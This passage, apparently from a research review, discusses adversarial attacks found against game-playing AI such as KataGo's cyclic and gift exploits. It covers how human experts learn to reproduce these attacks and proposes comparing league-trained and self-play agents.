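| KataGo | Ring attack developed against this network | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
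| KataGo | Attack with an unusually large ring | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | Won, and the easiest to carry out |

The gift attack is difficult for people because it requires a fine balance. KataGo has to rate the gift of two stones as worthwhile, but its search must not go a few moves deeper and reach the danger. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead, and if there are none, its search assumes the opponent will take the gift and examines what follows. The learned adversary, unlike a person, can apparently balance the whole board precisely enough to make this work at 512 visits.

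Ring attacks allow more room for error. The attacker can make KataGo's decisive mistake come many moves before the capture, so KataGo would have to search further ahead to see the capture. In the game Pelrine won after more than 20 attempts, the final threat to the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this made KataGo less likely to examine the move's effect on the ring.

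An ordinary rating is a poor guide to such weaknesses, as the vision transformer shows. It played 1,000 ranked games on KGS, mostly against people, and reached ninth place on the server. Yet Pelrine found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat with an attack copied from a machine. Ryan Li, a professional, beat it with the Flying Dagger opening without needing a machine's example. The researchers asked Li to avoid that opening in a second game, and Li lost.

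### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

People discover a counter-strategy more easily when each step towards it brings some reward. The Capture the Flag testers spent hours working out the agents' preferred routes, but avoiding even one of them probably made a capture easier. In Dota 2, a team that escaped a fight by becoming invisible gained something even if it later lost the game. But a half-finished ring attack gains nothing, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, which would encourage anyone studying the position to give up.

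Whether people can carry out a strategy depends on other things, such as how fast and precisely they have to play. The cyclic attack is hard to discover but not especially hard to perform, while the gift attack is hard both to discover and to perform. Perhaps many players could identify the weaknesses that the ten-win Dota 2 team exploited, but few could play well enough to use them. It is less clear how much skill the cyclic attack requires. The adversary ranked at about novice level in more than 2,300 public games on KGS, but it used search to calculate its moves, and Pelrine is an expert.

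A published example also helps people discover related attacks. After the cyclic attack became known, online players found new arrangements of rings that worked against KataGo. The set of strategies people can reach therefore grows when a machine finds one they can understand. An agent that has withstood public play for years can then become beatable within weeks.

A test in which people have only their own ideas can underestimate what they will be able to do later with ideas from others. A learned adversary cannot fully replace human players, because some of its attacks are too precise for people to copy and it may miss plans that people would think of. Asking an expert to copy the adversary's attacks, as Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues did, takes little effort and helps show which attacks matter in human play.

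These tests do not show whether league training protects an agent against people better than self-play does. The final AlphaStar came from a league, but its opponents could not knowingly play it again. OpenAI Five and the Go programs were trained with forms of self-play, and people could knowingly play them repeatedly. ROA-Star's matches came closest to a fair test of a league, because the professionals could study recordings and adapt over 20 games each. To compare the two methods directly, researchers could take a league agent and a self-play agent of similar strength in the same game and train an adversary against each. The same experts would then study the adversaries' games and get a few dozen attempts at each agent. If they needed many more attempts to beat the league agent, that would be good evidence that its exploiters had covered strategies that people can use.
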